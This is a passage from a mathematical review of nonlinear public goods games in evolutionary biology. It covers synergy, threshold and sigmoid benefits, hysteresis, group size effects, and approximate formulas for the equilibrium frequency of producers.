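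Discounting does not save producers in this model. Coexistence requires r > n, and in the linear game producers would then take over completely, so a lower w only makes room for non-producers. By contrast, in the example at the start of the section, diminishing returns kept producers alive at costs that would eliminate them in a linear game. The results differ because the models hold different things constant. Archetti's function fixes the benefit of a full group, so a concave shape makes the first producers more valuable. Hauert and colleagues fix the contribution of the first producer, so a concave shape makes later ones less valuable. Whether diminishing returns "favour cooperation" therefore depends on which quantity is held constant.

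Group size also affects the outcome. Suppose that each member's share of the first contribution, r/n, stays at 0.6 and w = 1.1. In groups of up to six, producers disappear unless everyone starts as a producer. In groups of seven they take over if they start above 89 per cent, and in groups of 20 if they start above 27 per cent. Hauert and colleagues describe the opposite order for synergy, with two stable states in small groups, but their condition w^(n−1) > n/r gives the order here. The result for large groups is somewhat doubtful, because synergy cannot compound indefinitely. At w = 1.5 the twentieth producer would add about 2,200 times as much as the first.

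The limit to one interior rest point also depends on non-producers not competing for the good. Hauert and colleagues modeled such competition by multiplying a non-producer's benefit by a factor u below 1 for each other non-producer in the group. In groups of three with r = 2.7 and w = 0.9, producers die out without this competition. With u = 0.2, there are two interior rest points, an unstable one at a producer frequency of 0.09 and a stable one at 0.79, so producers can persist although a lone producer loses and returns diminish.

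### A multiplication factor that changes with the number of producers

Hauert and McAvoy make the game nonlinear in another way. They keep the common pool of the linear game but let the factor that multiplies it change in equal steps, from r − a with one producer to r + a when all n produce:

r(j) = r − a + 2a·(j−1)/(n−1), b(j) = c·j·r(j)/n.

Returns diminish if a is negative and increase if it is positive. The benefit is a quadratic function of j, so the marginal benefits change in equal steps:

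Δb_i = (c/n) · (r − a + 4a·i/(n−1)).

Since an individual has (n−1)x producers among its companions on average, M(x) = (c/n)·(r − a + 4a·x). The gradient is a straight line for groups of any size, as it is for pairs, and calculating with the average group gives the right answer here. (Two of the paper's equations for the mean payoffs and the dynamics have the sign of the slope reversed, but its formula for the rest point is correct.) Setting M(x) = c gives

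x* = (n − r + a)/(4a) = 1/4 + (n − r)/(4a).

With n = 8 and r = 5, producers disappear in the linear game. Under diminishing returns, they coexist with non-producers only if a is below −3, because a lone producer's contribution is then multiplied by more than 8 and its own share exceeds what it contributed. Under increasing returns with a above 1, a player gains by producing when the other seven all produce, so a population of all producers and a population of all non-producers are both stable. Producers disappear for any a between −3 and 1.

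| a | Factor for a lone producer | Factor when all produce | Interior rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 9 | 1 | 0.06, stable |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 0.63, unstable |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.40, unstable |

The rest point is below one quarter in the stable case and above one quarter in the unstable case. If r = n, it is exactly one quarter for any value of a.

Coexistence in this example needs returns that diminish very strongly. At a = −4, the benefit is highest with four producers, and each additional producer lowers it, until eight producers only get their contributions back. This decline follows from r = 5 and n = 8, for which the last marginal benefit is negative whenever a is below −3. A good that harms the group in excess, such as the acid from glycolysis in tumours, could behave like this, but an enzyme whose effect merely saturates could not.

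### How far coexistence solves the social dilemma

A stable mixture has a higher mean payoff than a population without producers, but a few more producers would always raise it further. The mean payoff, B(x) − c·x, has the slope n·M(x) − c. At an interior rest point M(x) = c, so the slope is (n−1)·c, which is positive. Selection does not add these producers because it depends on each producer's own payoff, which includes only one nth of the benefit they add to the group.

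Peña and Nöldeke prove a more general result, which also covers costs that vary. They call an action cooperative if everyone does better when all take it than when nobody does, and if an individual who switches to it never lowers a companion's payoff and sometimes raises it. In every game with such an action, whatever the group size, the frequency of producers in a stable state never exceeds the frequency that maximises the mean payoff.

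How much is lost varies a good deal. For the concave benefit in groups of five at c = 0.1, the mean payoff is 0.84 at the stable mixture and 0.90 if everyone produces, so coexistence achieves most of what is possible. In the volunteer's dilemma the loss grows with the group. The mean payoff there is highest at x = 1 − (c/n)^(1/(n−1)), which at c = 0.2 gives:

| Group size n | Mean payoff at the stable mixture | Best frequency of producers | Mean payoff at that frequency | Mean payoff if members take turns |
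|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The frequency of producers that maximizes mean payoff is well below 1, because a second producer in a group adds no benefit. If everyone produced, the mean payoff would be 0.80, the same as in the mixture.

Taking turns does better than any random mixture because each group always has exactly one producer. Archetti points to Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and alternate as sentinels with little overlap. Their non-breeding helpers make it easier to divide the labour. But Arabian babblers also keep watch cooperatively, and their group members differ little in how often they give the alarm.

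Relatedness closes part of the gap without coordination. If R is the average relatedness within the group, an individual gives its companions' benefits a weight of R, and Archetti's equilibrium becomes

x* = 1 − (c/(1 + R(n−1)))^(1/(n−1)).

In groups of five at c = 0.2, the frequency of producers rises from 0.33 among unrelated individuals to 0.49 at R = 0.5 and 0.55 at R = 1, the best frequency in the table. Larger groups can still be worse. Archetti finds that if failure does less damage to each member as the group grows, failure is usually least likely at an intermediate group size.

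With increasing returns, no mixture of producers and non-producers is stable. M(x) rises with x, so the mean payoff is convex in x and has its maximum at one of the ends. When both ends are stable, the maximum is at x = 1, because the last producer raises each member's benefit by more than c. The population then either reaches this best state or loses all its producers, depending on which side of the unstable rest point it starts on.

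## Thresholds and S-shaped benefits

Some tasks fail unless enough individuals take part, and participants beyond that number add little. Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, give the examples of group hunts by lions, African wild dogs, chimpanzees and Harris' hawks, in which several animals have to cut off the prey's escape routes, and of bacteria whose secreted compounds work only if enough cells produce them. Returns in such cases first increase and then diminish, so the net gain from producing can change sign twice as the share of producers rises. The population can then have two interior rest points, the lower one unstable and the upper one stable.

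### The decisive producer

The simplest benefit of this kind is a step from 0 to 1 at k producers, with k between 2 and n − 1. Its only non-zero marginal benefit is Δb_(k−1), so the average over random groups has a single term:

M(x) = (n−1)! / ((k−1)! (n−k)!) · x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k).

This is the probability that exactly k − 1 of an individual's companions produce, in which case the individual's own choice decides whether the group succeeds. It is zero when nobody else produces, because one producer is too few, and when everybody else does, because the group succeeds without another.

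Differentiating gives

x(1−x) · M′(x) = M(x) · (k − 1 − (n−1)x).

M therefore rises until x = (k−1)/(n−1) and falls afterwards. At the peak, an individual has on average k − 1 producers among its companions, the number at which its own contribution is decisive.

The same formula shows how fast the population returns to a stable mixture. At an interior rest point M(x) = c, so a small deviation changes exponentially at the rate c·(k − 1 − (n−1)x). It shrinks if the average number of producing companions, (n−1)x, is above k − 1 and grows if that number is below k − 1.

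### Five individuals, three of whom must produce

For n = 5 and k = 3 the formula becomes M(x) = 6x²(1−x)², which has its maximum of 0.375 at x = 1/2. The polynomial has degree four, but its symmetry allows an exact solution of M(x) = c:

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)·√(1 − 4·√(c/6)).

At c = 0.2 the unstable rest point is 0.240 and the stable one is 0.760. A population that starts below 0.240 loses its producers, while one that starts above it ends with 76 per cent producers, even when almost everybody produces at the start. Populations that start close to the unstable point leave it slowly. Producers need about 15 units of time to rise from 25 to 50 per cent, but only 7 to rise from 30 to 50 per cent.

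The population returns to either stable state at nearly the same rate after a small disturbance. Near x = 0 a small share of producers shrinks at a rate of 0.2, and near x = 0.760 a deviation shrinks at a rate of 0.208, halving in about 3.3 units of time. The two states differ more in the size of disturbance from which the population recovers. It returns to x = 0 after any influx of producers below 24 per cent, and to the mixture after a fall in the share of producers of up to 52 percentage points.

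| Cost c | Unstable rest point | Stable mixture | Groups that succeed at the mixture | Mean payoff at the mixture | Rate of return to the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.848 | 97% | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.760 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.662 | 78% | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 0.35 | 0.408 | 0.592 | 67% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 0.375 | 0.5 | – | – | – | – |

At a cost of exactly 0.375 the two rest points coincide, and above it the population loses its producers from any start.

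### Why a lower cost does not bring producers back

Mathematicians call the merging of an unstable and a stable rest point a saddle-node bifurcation. (The name comes from systems with two variables, where the unstable point is a saddle and the stable one a node.) Close to x = 1/2, M(x) is approximately 0.375 − 3(x − 1/2)², so just below the critical cost the rest points lie at about

x = 1/2 ± √((0.375 − c)/3).

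Because of the square root, the two points approach each other ever faster as the cost rises. At c = 0.37 they are still 0.08 apart, and a further increase of 0.005 removes both. Just before the mixture vanishes, half the population still produces, half the groups still succeed and the mean payoff is about 0.31. Just after, all three fall to zero. The only sign in the model that this loss is near is slower recovery from small deviations, which take 11 units of time to halve at c = 0.37.

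Suppose that the fraction of producers is 0.760 when the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and that the cost later returns to 0.2. At the higher cost, β is negative everywhere, but only slightly so near x = 1/2, where the decline almost stalls. The fraction of producers takes about 39 units of time to fall from 0.760 to 0.240. If the cost comes down before then, the mixture recovers. If it comes down later, producers continue to decline even at the original cost. At a cost of 0.6, the same fall takes only about 8 units of time.

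Lowering the production cost c further does little to help producers return once they are gone. Since M(0) = 0, rare producers lose c on average whenever c is positive. Even at c = 0.01, they need a starting share above 4 per cent to spread. Bach and colleagues describe the unstable point as a barrier against introducing cooperation into a population of defectors.

Archetti and Scheuring note the same one-way loss in the three-player game and call it hysteresis, meaning that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Boza and Számadó use "hysteresis point" for the highest cost at which a stable mixture exists. These results assume an infinite population without mutation or immigration. In a finite population, chance can move the frequency across the barrier in either direction.

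### Which thresholds allow the highest cost

The largest value of M depends on the threshold. For groups of five:

| Threshold k | Highest cost that allows a mixture | Rest points at c = 0.2 (unstable, stable) | Rest points at c = 0.4 (unstable, stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.422 | 0.060, 0.550 | 0.184, 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.240, 0.760 | none |
| 4 | 0.422 | 0.450, 0.940 | 0.675, 0.816 |

A higher threshold raises both rest points, so producers are more common at the mixture but need a larger initial share to reach it. The highest tolerable cost, however, is lowest for the intermediate threshold. With a threshold of three, M peaks when exactly half the population produces. The number of producers among an individual's companions varies most between groups at that frequency, so any single number, including the decisive one, is relatively unlikely.

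At a cost of 0.4, raising the threshold from two to three therefore eliminates the producers, and raising it from three to four makes a mixture possible again. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* reports more generally that, if participation is costly enough, cooperation reaches higher levels with low or high thresholds than with intermediate ones, where it may not evolve at all. With a high threshold, however, a population must start with many producers. At k = 4 and c = 0.4, they must make up more than two thirds of it.

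Group size matters too, but how much depends on the threshold:

| Group size n | Highest cost if a bare majority must produce | Highest cost if all but one must produce |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.422 |
| 9 | 0.273 | 0.393 |
| 21 | 0.176 | 0.377 |
| 101 | 0.080 | 0.370 |

Boza and Számadó calculate the highest cost at which cooperation can persist for thresholds of n/2 and n − 1, and conclude that large groups can maintain cooperation only if the cost is relatively low. This is true of the majority threshold, for which the highest cost approaches zero as groups grow. With a threshold of n − 1, it levels off at 1/e, about 0.368, so a group of 101 can maintain cooperation at nearly the same cost as a group of nine. This is because an individual's choice matters whenever exactly one of its companions does not produce, which can remain fairly likely in a group of any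 size.

### Five outcomes for a sigmoid benefit

A smooth S-shaped benefit differs from a step in one important respect. Even the first and the last producer add something, so Δb_0 and Δb_(n−1) are positive. M(x) starts at Δb_0, rises to a single maximum and falls to Δb_(n−1). If one draws the cost as a horizontal line across this curve, producers increase wherever the curve is above the line and decrease wherever it is below. Moving the line down from above the maximum gives these outcomes:

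| Position of the cost | Outcome when both types are present |
|---|---|
| c above the maximum of M | no producers |
| c below the maximum but above both Δb_0 and Δb_(n−1) | no producers or a mixture, depending on the start |
| Δb_0 < c ≤ Δb_(n−1) | no producers or all producers, depending on the start |
| Δb_(n−1) < c ≤ Δb_0 | a mixture from any start |
| c at or below both Δb_0 and Δb_(n−1) | all producers from any start |

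No single benefit function can produce all five outcomes. If the first producer adds more than the last, the line reaches Δb_0 first and the third outcome cannot occur. If the last adds more, the fourth cannot occur. If they add the same amount, the population goes straight from the second outcome to the fifth. For the logistic benefit in Archetti's review, Δb_0 is larger than Δb_(n−1) if the inflection position h is below 0.5, and smaller if h is above 0.5.

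The following example uses groups of five and a steepness s of 10, and compares inflection points at h = 0.3 and h = 0.7. The five marginal benefits are 0.233, 0.486, 0.233, 0.043 and 0.006 when h = 0.3, and the same values in reverse order when h = 0.7.

| Cost c | Early inflection, h = 0.3 | Late inflection, h = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.332 | no producers | no producers |
| 0.233 to 0.332 | none or a mixture; at c = 0.3 the barrier is 0.09 and the mixture 0.36 | none or a mixture; at c = 0.3 the barrier is 0.64 and the mixture 0.91 |
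| 0.006 to 0.233 | a mixture; 0.74 at c = 0.1 | none or all; at c = 0.1 the barrier is 0.26 |
| below 0.006 | all producers | all producers |

Both populations lose their producers when the cost exceeds 0.332, but producers can return at different costs. With the early inflection, a few new producers can spread once the cost falls below 0.233, because a lone producer then gains from its own contribution. With the late inflection, the cost must fall below 0.006. With a step benefit whose threshold is two or more producers, a few new producers cannot spread at any positive cost. How far the cost must fall for producers to return therefore depends on Δb_0, the benefit a single producer obtains for itself. An experimenter could in principle measure Δb_0 by adding one producer to a group that has none.

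In proving that a critical cost exists, Bach and colleagues had assumed that the second differences of the benefit fall steadily as producers are added. Peña and colleagues showed that this condition is unnecessary and that the result holds for every sigmoid benefit. (In their wording there are two interior rest points at any cost below the critical one. This needs the further condition that the cost exceeds both Δb_0 and Δb_(n−1), as the table shows.)

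### From the linear game to the step

The steepness s determines how far the outcomes differ from those of the linear game. With h = 0.5 and groups of five:

| Steepness s | Producers disappear above this cost | Producers take over from any start up to this cost | Stable mixture at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (linear) | 0.200 | 0.200 | none |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.185 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.239 | 0.126 | 0.79 |
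| 10 | 0.293 | 0.041 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.344 | 0.002 | 0.77 |
| very large (step) | 0.375 | 0 | 0.76 |

Steeper benefits allow established producers to persist at higher costs, but they also stop rare producers from invading at lower costs. Between the highest cost at which rare producers can invade and the highest at which established producers can persist, the population ends up with either no producers or a mixture of producers and non-producers. This range doesn't exist in the linear game, and it widens as benefits get steeper until it covers all costs below 0.375 for a step function.

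Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games*, present the linear game and the threshold game as opposite extremes of one general game, and show that every case in between can have a stable mixture. They conclude that coexistence is the typical outcome of most social dilemmas and requires neither relatedness nor repeated encounters. The table supports the first claim, but whether coexistence is typical depends on the cost and the starting point. At s = 2, a mixture exists only for costs between 0.185 and 0.208. Wherever the table allows a mixture, it also allows a population without producers.

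In their review, Archetti and Scheuring add that steepness has little effect on where the mixture lies unless the benefit is almost linear, so a threshold game can approximate many social dilemmas. The last column supports this at c = 0.2, but the approximation is worse when c is smaller. At c = 0.1 the step gives a mixture with 85 per cent producers if they start above 15 per cent, whereas a benefit with s = 5 gives only producers, from any start. Czárán and Scheuring (2025), in *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas*, go further and treat the threshold and S-shaped games as qualitatively identical. But when c > 0, a step with an intermediate threshold has only the first two of the five outcomes, so replacing a gentle S-curve with a step can hide the fact that rare producers could invade.

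Boza and Számadó tested the approximation with simulations of groups of five. They report that the highest cost compatible with a mixture hardly changes once the steepness exceeds 1 per producer, which corresponds to s = 5 in Archetti's function. But in their printed formula, with a threshold of three, the highest cost rises from about 0.21 at a steepness of 1 to 0.35 at very high steepness. A step is probably a safe substitute only for benefits that rise from near zero to near their maximum within two or three producers.

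### When additional producers still help

In many hunts, success keeps increasing as the group grows beyond its minimum size. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two of them approach a herd from the sides and drive it towards one or two others that lie in wait. This method needs at least three lionesses and works better with four.

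Their model combines the linear game with a threshold. The benefit is zero if fewer than k individuals produce, and r·c·j/n for j ≥ k producers, where r is the factor that multiplies contributions. The producer that brings the group to its threshold releases the contributions of all k producers at once, so its marginal benefit is r·c·k/n. Each later producer adds r·c/n, as in the linear game. Averaging over random groups gives

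M(x) = (r·c/n) · R(x), with R(x) = k·p_(k−1)(x) + p_k(x) + … + p_(n−1)(x).

Here p_i(x) is again the probability of having i producers among the n − 1 others. Both the benefit and the threshold effect are proportional to c, so c cancels from the condition M(x) = c, and the outcome depends on r:

| Multiplication factor | Outcome | Range for n = 5, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| r/n < 1/R(k/n) | no producers | r below 3.31 |
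| 1/R(k/n) < r/n < 1 | no producers or a mixture | r from 3.31 to 5 |
| r/n > 1 | no producers or all producers | r above 5 |

Pacheco and colleagues prove in the supplement to their article that R has a single peak, at x = k/n, where its value is greater than 1. The critical ratio is therefore 1/R(k/n), as given in the supplement. The article gives it as R(k/n), which must be wrong because the critical ratio has to be below 1.

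The threshold helps producers in some games and harms them in others. In the linear game with groups of five, producers die out at r = 4. If the group needs three producers, the one that brings it to three gets back 2.4 times its contribution instead of 0.8 times, and producers settle at a stable frequency of 0.82 from any starting frequency above 0.41. At r = 6, producers take over from any start in the linear game, but with the threshold they do so only from a frequency above 0.29, because groups with one or two producers get no benefit.

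Pacheco and colleagues call the whole family of games "stag hunts", although when r is below n the upper stable state is a mixture of producers and non-producers. They include "three in a boat, two must row", the three-player threshold game from the earlier sections.

### Sharing the cost

Producers can also divide a fixed amount of work, as the two drivers in the snowdrift did. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, give the examples of building a church and stacking sandbags against a flood. The task has a total cost c and succeeds only if at least k individuals take part. If j ≥ k take part, each bears a cost of c/j. If fewer do, the task fails and each still bears a cost of c/k.

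Souza and colleagues proved that, for 1 < k < n, there are two interior rest points below a critical total cost, the upper one stable, and none above it. They also found that this critical cost rises with the threshold and can exceed the benefit each individual receives. For groups of five with a benefit of 1, the critical total costs are 0.95, 1.24 and 1.81 at thresholds of two, three and four. With k = 3 and a total cost of 1, there is an unstable rest point at 0.36 and a stable one at 0.70.

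Producers can survive when the cost exceeds the benefit because the benefit is measured per individual, while the cost is the total shared by all producers. Each of the five group members receives a benefit of 1 from a success, for a total of 5, and no producer bears more than c/k of the cost. At the critical total costs, this largest share is 0.47, 0.41 and 0.45 for thresholds of two, three and four. The corresponding limits for a constant cost are similar, at 0.42, 0.38 and 0.42, and are also lowest for the intermediate threshold. A higher threshold raises the critical total cost because it spreads the work over more individuals.

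Peña and colleagues extended the theorem to all positive costs that vary with the number of producers in a fixed way. Their proof uses only the signs of the gains, − + −, and the fact that the maximum of β falls as the overall level of the costs rises. The sudden loss of producers is therefore a general feature of thresholds, however a group divides the cost.

### Competition between groups

Boza and Számadó wanted to explain why lion prides contain both lions that regularly cooperate and "laggards" that hang back without being punished. In their basic model, groups of five need a minimum number of hunters, which can be set from one to five, and selection acts only on individuals. Simulations with at least 10,000 individuals reproduced the rest points calculated from β(x) = 0.

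They then added competition between groups, in which groups that earned more on average took over the territories of others. As long as every member had to help defend its group's territory, the hysteresis disappeared, so a population no longer had to start above a barrier to keep its producers. The most successful groups had close to the required number of hunters rather than the most hunters, because each hunter beyond the threshold costs the group c and adds nothing. When defence was voluntary and costly to those who took part, the hysteresis returned in the well-mixed population.

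Competition between groups can thus remove the barrier, but the mixture does not depend on such competition. Critics could object that even the basic model contains a hidden form of group selection, because groups form at the same time and individuals reproduce according to their average success across these groups. Károlyi and Scheuring examine this objection in *Cooperation in public goods game does not require assortment*. In their model, two randomly chosen individuals compare payoffs that they earned earlier among separate sets of random neighbours, and one may then copy the other. The population as a whole never divides into groups. The expected change in the frequency of producers still follows the same replicator equation, with the same two interior rest points at intermediate thresholds and low enough costs.

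## Calculating the equilibrium frequencies

The signs of the gains and the peak of β show how many mixtures a game has, but predicting the state of a particular population also requires the positions of those mixtures, which a computer can find for any given game. Two approximate formulas, one for gradual benefits in large groups and one for steep benefits, are less accurate but show directly how the positions depend on the cost, the steepness and the group size.

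### Finding the roots numerically

The five-player threshold game has a simple exact solution because its polynomial is symmetric. For most other games, the practical method is to evaluate β(x) at successive frequencies and narrow down where it changes sign.

De Casteljau's algorithm, which is common in computer graphics, evaluates β by repeated averaging. It starts with the list of gains and replaces each neighbouring pair with (1−x)·d_i + x·d_(i+1). Each round shortens the list by one, so after n − 1 rounds only β(x) is left. For the three-player game with gains (−0.32, 0.68, −0.32), the first round at x = 0.8 gives 0.48 and −0.12. The second gives 0.2 · 0.48 − 0.8 · 0.12 = 0, so 0.8 is a rest point.

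Every intermediate value lies between the smallest and the largest gain, so the calculation avoids the huge, nearly cancelling terms that arise when a program multiplies out the polynomial. Rounding errors therefore stay small even in groups of a thousand. If the gains have a single peak and β has two roots, one lies on each side of the maximum of β. Halving the interval on each side 20 times then locates each root to within one millionth. The limit of about 50 players mentioned earlier applies only to exact solutions by computer algebra.

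### A smooth curve for large groups

Let f(z) be the benefit in a group where a fraction z of the members produce, so that b(j) = f(j/n). The mean benefit over random groups is then

B(x) = Σ n! / (j! (n−j)!) · x^j · (1−x)^(n−j) · f(j/n), for j = 0 to n.

This is a Bernstein polynomial. By Bernstein's theorem, B(x) converges uniformly to f(x) as n grows if f is continuous. Konstantopoulos, Yuan and Zazanis (2016) present his probabilistic proof in *Polynomial approximations to continuous functions and stochastic compositions*. The fraction of producers in a random group has mean x and variance x(1−x)/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that it differs from x by more than ε is at most 1/(4nε²). When n is large, almost every group therefore has a fraction of producers close to x and a benefit close to f(x).

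Selection depends on M(x), which is exactly B′(x)/n. If B is close to f and f is smooth enough for the slopes to converge as well, then

M(x) ≈ f′(x)/n,

and the interior rest points solve f′(x) = cn.

For the logistic benefit f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(s(h−x))), the slope is s·f·(1−f). The condition becomes f(1−f) = cn/s, a quadratic equation with the solutions f = (1 ± q)/2, where

q = √(1 − 4cn/s).

Solving the logistic function for x gives

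x = h ± (1/s) · ln((1+q)/(1−q)).

The upper solution is stable and the lower one unstable. They lie at equal distances from the inflection point h and merge there when c = s/(4n). For larger c, the formula gives no interior rest point. If the benefit is normalised to run from 0 to 1, c·(f(1) − f(0)) replaces c in these expressions.

Cost and group size enter the formula only through the product cn. For s = 10 and c = 0.05, a mixture of producers and non-producers is possible only in groups of up to 50. The highest cost that allows a mixture falls as 1/n because the curve f is fixed, so each individual in a larger group moves the group a smaller distance along the curve.

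The formula always returns a pair of points, even in games that have only one interior rest point. With n = 10, h = 0.4, s = 10 and a cost of 0.02, it places an unstable point at 0.013. But the first producer adds 0.029, which exceeds the cost, so rare producers can invade and this unstable point does not exist. Archetti requires only that c exceed the smaller of Δb_0 and Δb_(n−1), which is 0.004 here, but there are two interior rest points only if c also exceeds the larger. It is safer to determine the regime from the signs of the gains first and then use the formula for the positions.

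Large groups also simplify the calculation in other games. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025) analyzes a game with rewards and punishments in which part of the equilibrium equation contains high powers of x and 1 − x. As groups grow, these powers vanish except when x is very close to 0 or 1, and that part of the equation approaches a straight line.

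### The error of the smooth formula

For the unnormalised logistic benefit with n = 10, h = 0.4, s = 10 and c = 0.05, q = 0.894 and the formula gives rest points at 0.111 and 0.689, but the roots of β are about 0.047 and 0.770. At the predicted stable point of 0.689, one more producer adds 0.082 to the benefit on average, which exceeds the cost of 0.05, so the frequency of producers is still increasing there.

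The error comes mainly from variation between groups. At x = 0.4, the fraction of producers in groups of ten has a standard deviation of 0.155, while the steep part of the benefit curve extends only about 1/s = 0.1 on either side of h. Many groups are therefore on the flat parts of the curve even when the average group is on the steep part. Averaging over the groups lowers the peak of M and raises its flanks, which moves the two rest points apart. It also lowers the highest cost that allows a mixture from the predicted 0.25 to 0.176. The formula cannot underestimate this cost, because no Δb_i exceeds s/(4n) and so their average cannot either.

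*Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) studies a related model in which individuals choose how much to contribute. It follows small changes in a population where everyone contributes nearly the same amount, so all groups are nearly alike. With a logistic benefit, the equilibrium contributions come from a quadratic equation of the same kind, with no further approximation needed for random group composition.

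Elizaveta Voronovskaya found the size of the error in Bernstein's theorem in 1932. For a function with a continuous second derivative,

n · (B(x) − f(x)) → x(1−x)·f″(x)/2 as n grows.

The right-hand side is half the curvature of f multiplied by n times the variance of the group's composition. The example f(x) = x² confirms the sign. Its average over random groups is x² + x(1−x)/n, which lies above x², as it should for a convex function. (Archetti's review prints the theorem with the sign reversed.)

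The rest points depend on the slope of B, so they need the corresponding error for derivatives. Volkov (2026), in *Sharp Simultaneous Asymptotic Expansions for Sample-Mean Operators from Natural Exponential Families*, gives it for functions with three continuous derivatives:

n·M(x) ≈ f′(x) + ((1−2x)·f″(x) + x(1−x)·f‴(x)) / (2n).

Dividing the error by the slope of f′ shows how far a rest point moves. The first-order shift is

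−((1−2x) + x(1−x)·f‴(x)/f″(x)) / (2n),

evaluated at the point that the smooth formula predicts. The next table uses h = 0.4 and s = 10 and lowers the cost as groups grow, keeping cn at 0.5, so that the uncorrected formula always gives the same answer.

| Group size n | Cost c | Smooth formula | With first-order shift | Roots of β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.111, 0.689 | 0.034, 0.791 | 0.047, 0.770 |
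| 100 | 0.005 | 0.111, 0.689 | 0.104, 0.699 | 0.104, 0.699 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.111, 0.689 | 0.110, 0.690 | 0.110, 0.690 |

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In groups of ten the correction has the right sign but is too large, and in groups of 100 it is accurate to three decimal places.

Relative to f′, the error grows roughly as s²/n, where s is the steepness of the benefit and n is the group size, because each derivative of the logistic function brings another factor of s. A benefit that is twice as steep therefore needs groups four times as large for the same accuracy. The smooth formula doesn't apply to a true step, because f has no slope at the threshold.

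### A parabola for steep benefits

In a threshold game, M(x) is the probability that exactly k − 1 companions produce. It peaks at x̂ = (k−1)/(n−1), and the equation for its slope from the previous section can be written as

M′(x)/M(x) = −(n−1)(x−x̂) / (x(1−x)).

Close to the peak, x(1−x) is nearly x̂(1−x̂). Replacing it by this constant and integrating gives a bell curve,

M(x) ≈ c_max · e^(−(x−x̂)²/(2v)), with v = x̂(1−x̂)/(n−1),

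where c_max is the height of the peak and so the highest cost that allows a mixture. Near the top, a bell curve is almost a parabola, c_max · (1 − (x−x̂)²/(2v)). Setting this equal to c gives the formula that Archetti and Scheuring published in 2011:

x = x̂ ± √(2v · (1 − c/c_max)).

The height of the peak contains factorials. Stirling's approximation, m! ≈ √(2πm)·(m/e)^m, removes them, and the powers cancel to leave

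c_max ≈ √((n−1) / (2π(k−1)(n−k))).

For the five-player game with a threshold of three, x̂ = 1/2, v = 1/16 and c_max ≈ 0.399. At c = 0.2 the formula gives rest points of 0.250 and 0.750, close to the exact values of 0.240 and 0.760. This accuracy is partly luck, because two errors offset each other. Stirling's approximation makes the peak too high, which moves the rest points apart, while the parabola falls too quickly, which moves them together. Using the exact peak of 0.375 in the formula, as Archetti and Scheuring do in their review, gives the slightly worse values 0.258 and 0.742.

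The parabola is accurate only if the cost c is not far below c_max. As c approaches zero, the true rest points approach 0 and 1, but the formula never places them more than √(2v) from x̂. Using the bell curve instead of the parabola replaces 1 − c/c_max with ln(c_max/c), which improves the accuracy in large groups. The table uses the value of c_max from Stirling's approximation for both versions.

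| Group size and threshold | Cost c | Parabola | Bell curve | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 5, k = 3 | 0.2 | 0.250, 0.750 | 0.206, 0.794 | 0.240, 0.760 |
| n = 5, k = 3 | 0.01 | 0.151, 0.849 | outside 0 to 1 | 0.043, 0.957 |
| n = 101, k = 51 | 0.07 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.474, 0.526 | 0.475, 0.525 |
| n = 101, k = 51 | 0.01 | 0.434, 0.566 | 0.398, 0.602 | 0.399, 0.601 |

Archetti applies the step formula to a sigmoid benefit by setting k = hn, and finds it more precise than the smooth formula if the sigmoid is steep. Which formula is accurate depends on how the width of the steep part, about 1/s, compares with the spread of group compositions, √(x(1−x)/n). The smooth formula applies if the steep part is much wider than this spread, and the step formula applies if it is much narrower. In the ten-player example the two are similar and neither formula is accurate. Even when solved exactly,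 a step at k = 4 has rest points at 0.105 and 0.636 instead of 0.047 and 0.770. The rest points of such games have to be computed numerically.

### How the highest cost falls with group size

If the threshold is a fixed share κ of the group, then k = κn, and for large n Stirling's formula becomes

c_max ≈ 1 / √(2πκ(1−κ)·n).

The number of producers among the other group members typically varies over a range proportional to √n, so the chance that it is exactly one short of the threshold shrinks as 1/√n. The highest sustainable cost therefore also falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the group size halves it.

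When a bare majority must produce, the highest cost at which producers can persist is approximately √(2/(π(n−1))). This gives 0.399, 0.282, 0.178 and 0.080 for groups of 5, 9, 21 and 101, compared with exact values of 0.375, 0.273, 0.176 and 0.080. At a cost of 0.2, the approximation implies that producers can persist in groups of up to about 17. The exact highest cost is 0.209 for groups of 15 and 0.196 for groups of 17, so a group of 17 is slightly too large.

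For a fixed s, a logistic benefit behaves like a step while groups are small relative to s², and the highest cost falls roughly as 1/√n. In much larger groups, the smooth formula applies and the highest cost falls as 1/n. For h = 0.5 and s = 100, the two formulas give the same cost in groups of about 1,000. Near this crossover, both formulas overestimate it. In the ten-player example, they give 0.25 and 0.28, while the exact value is 0.176.

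The result is different if the required number of producers stays the same as the group grows. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, prove that the highest cost then falls with every added member, but only towards a positive limit:

(k−1)^(k−1) · e^(−(k−1)) / (k−1)!.

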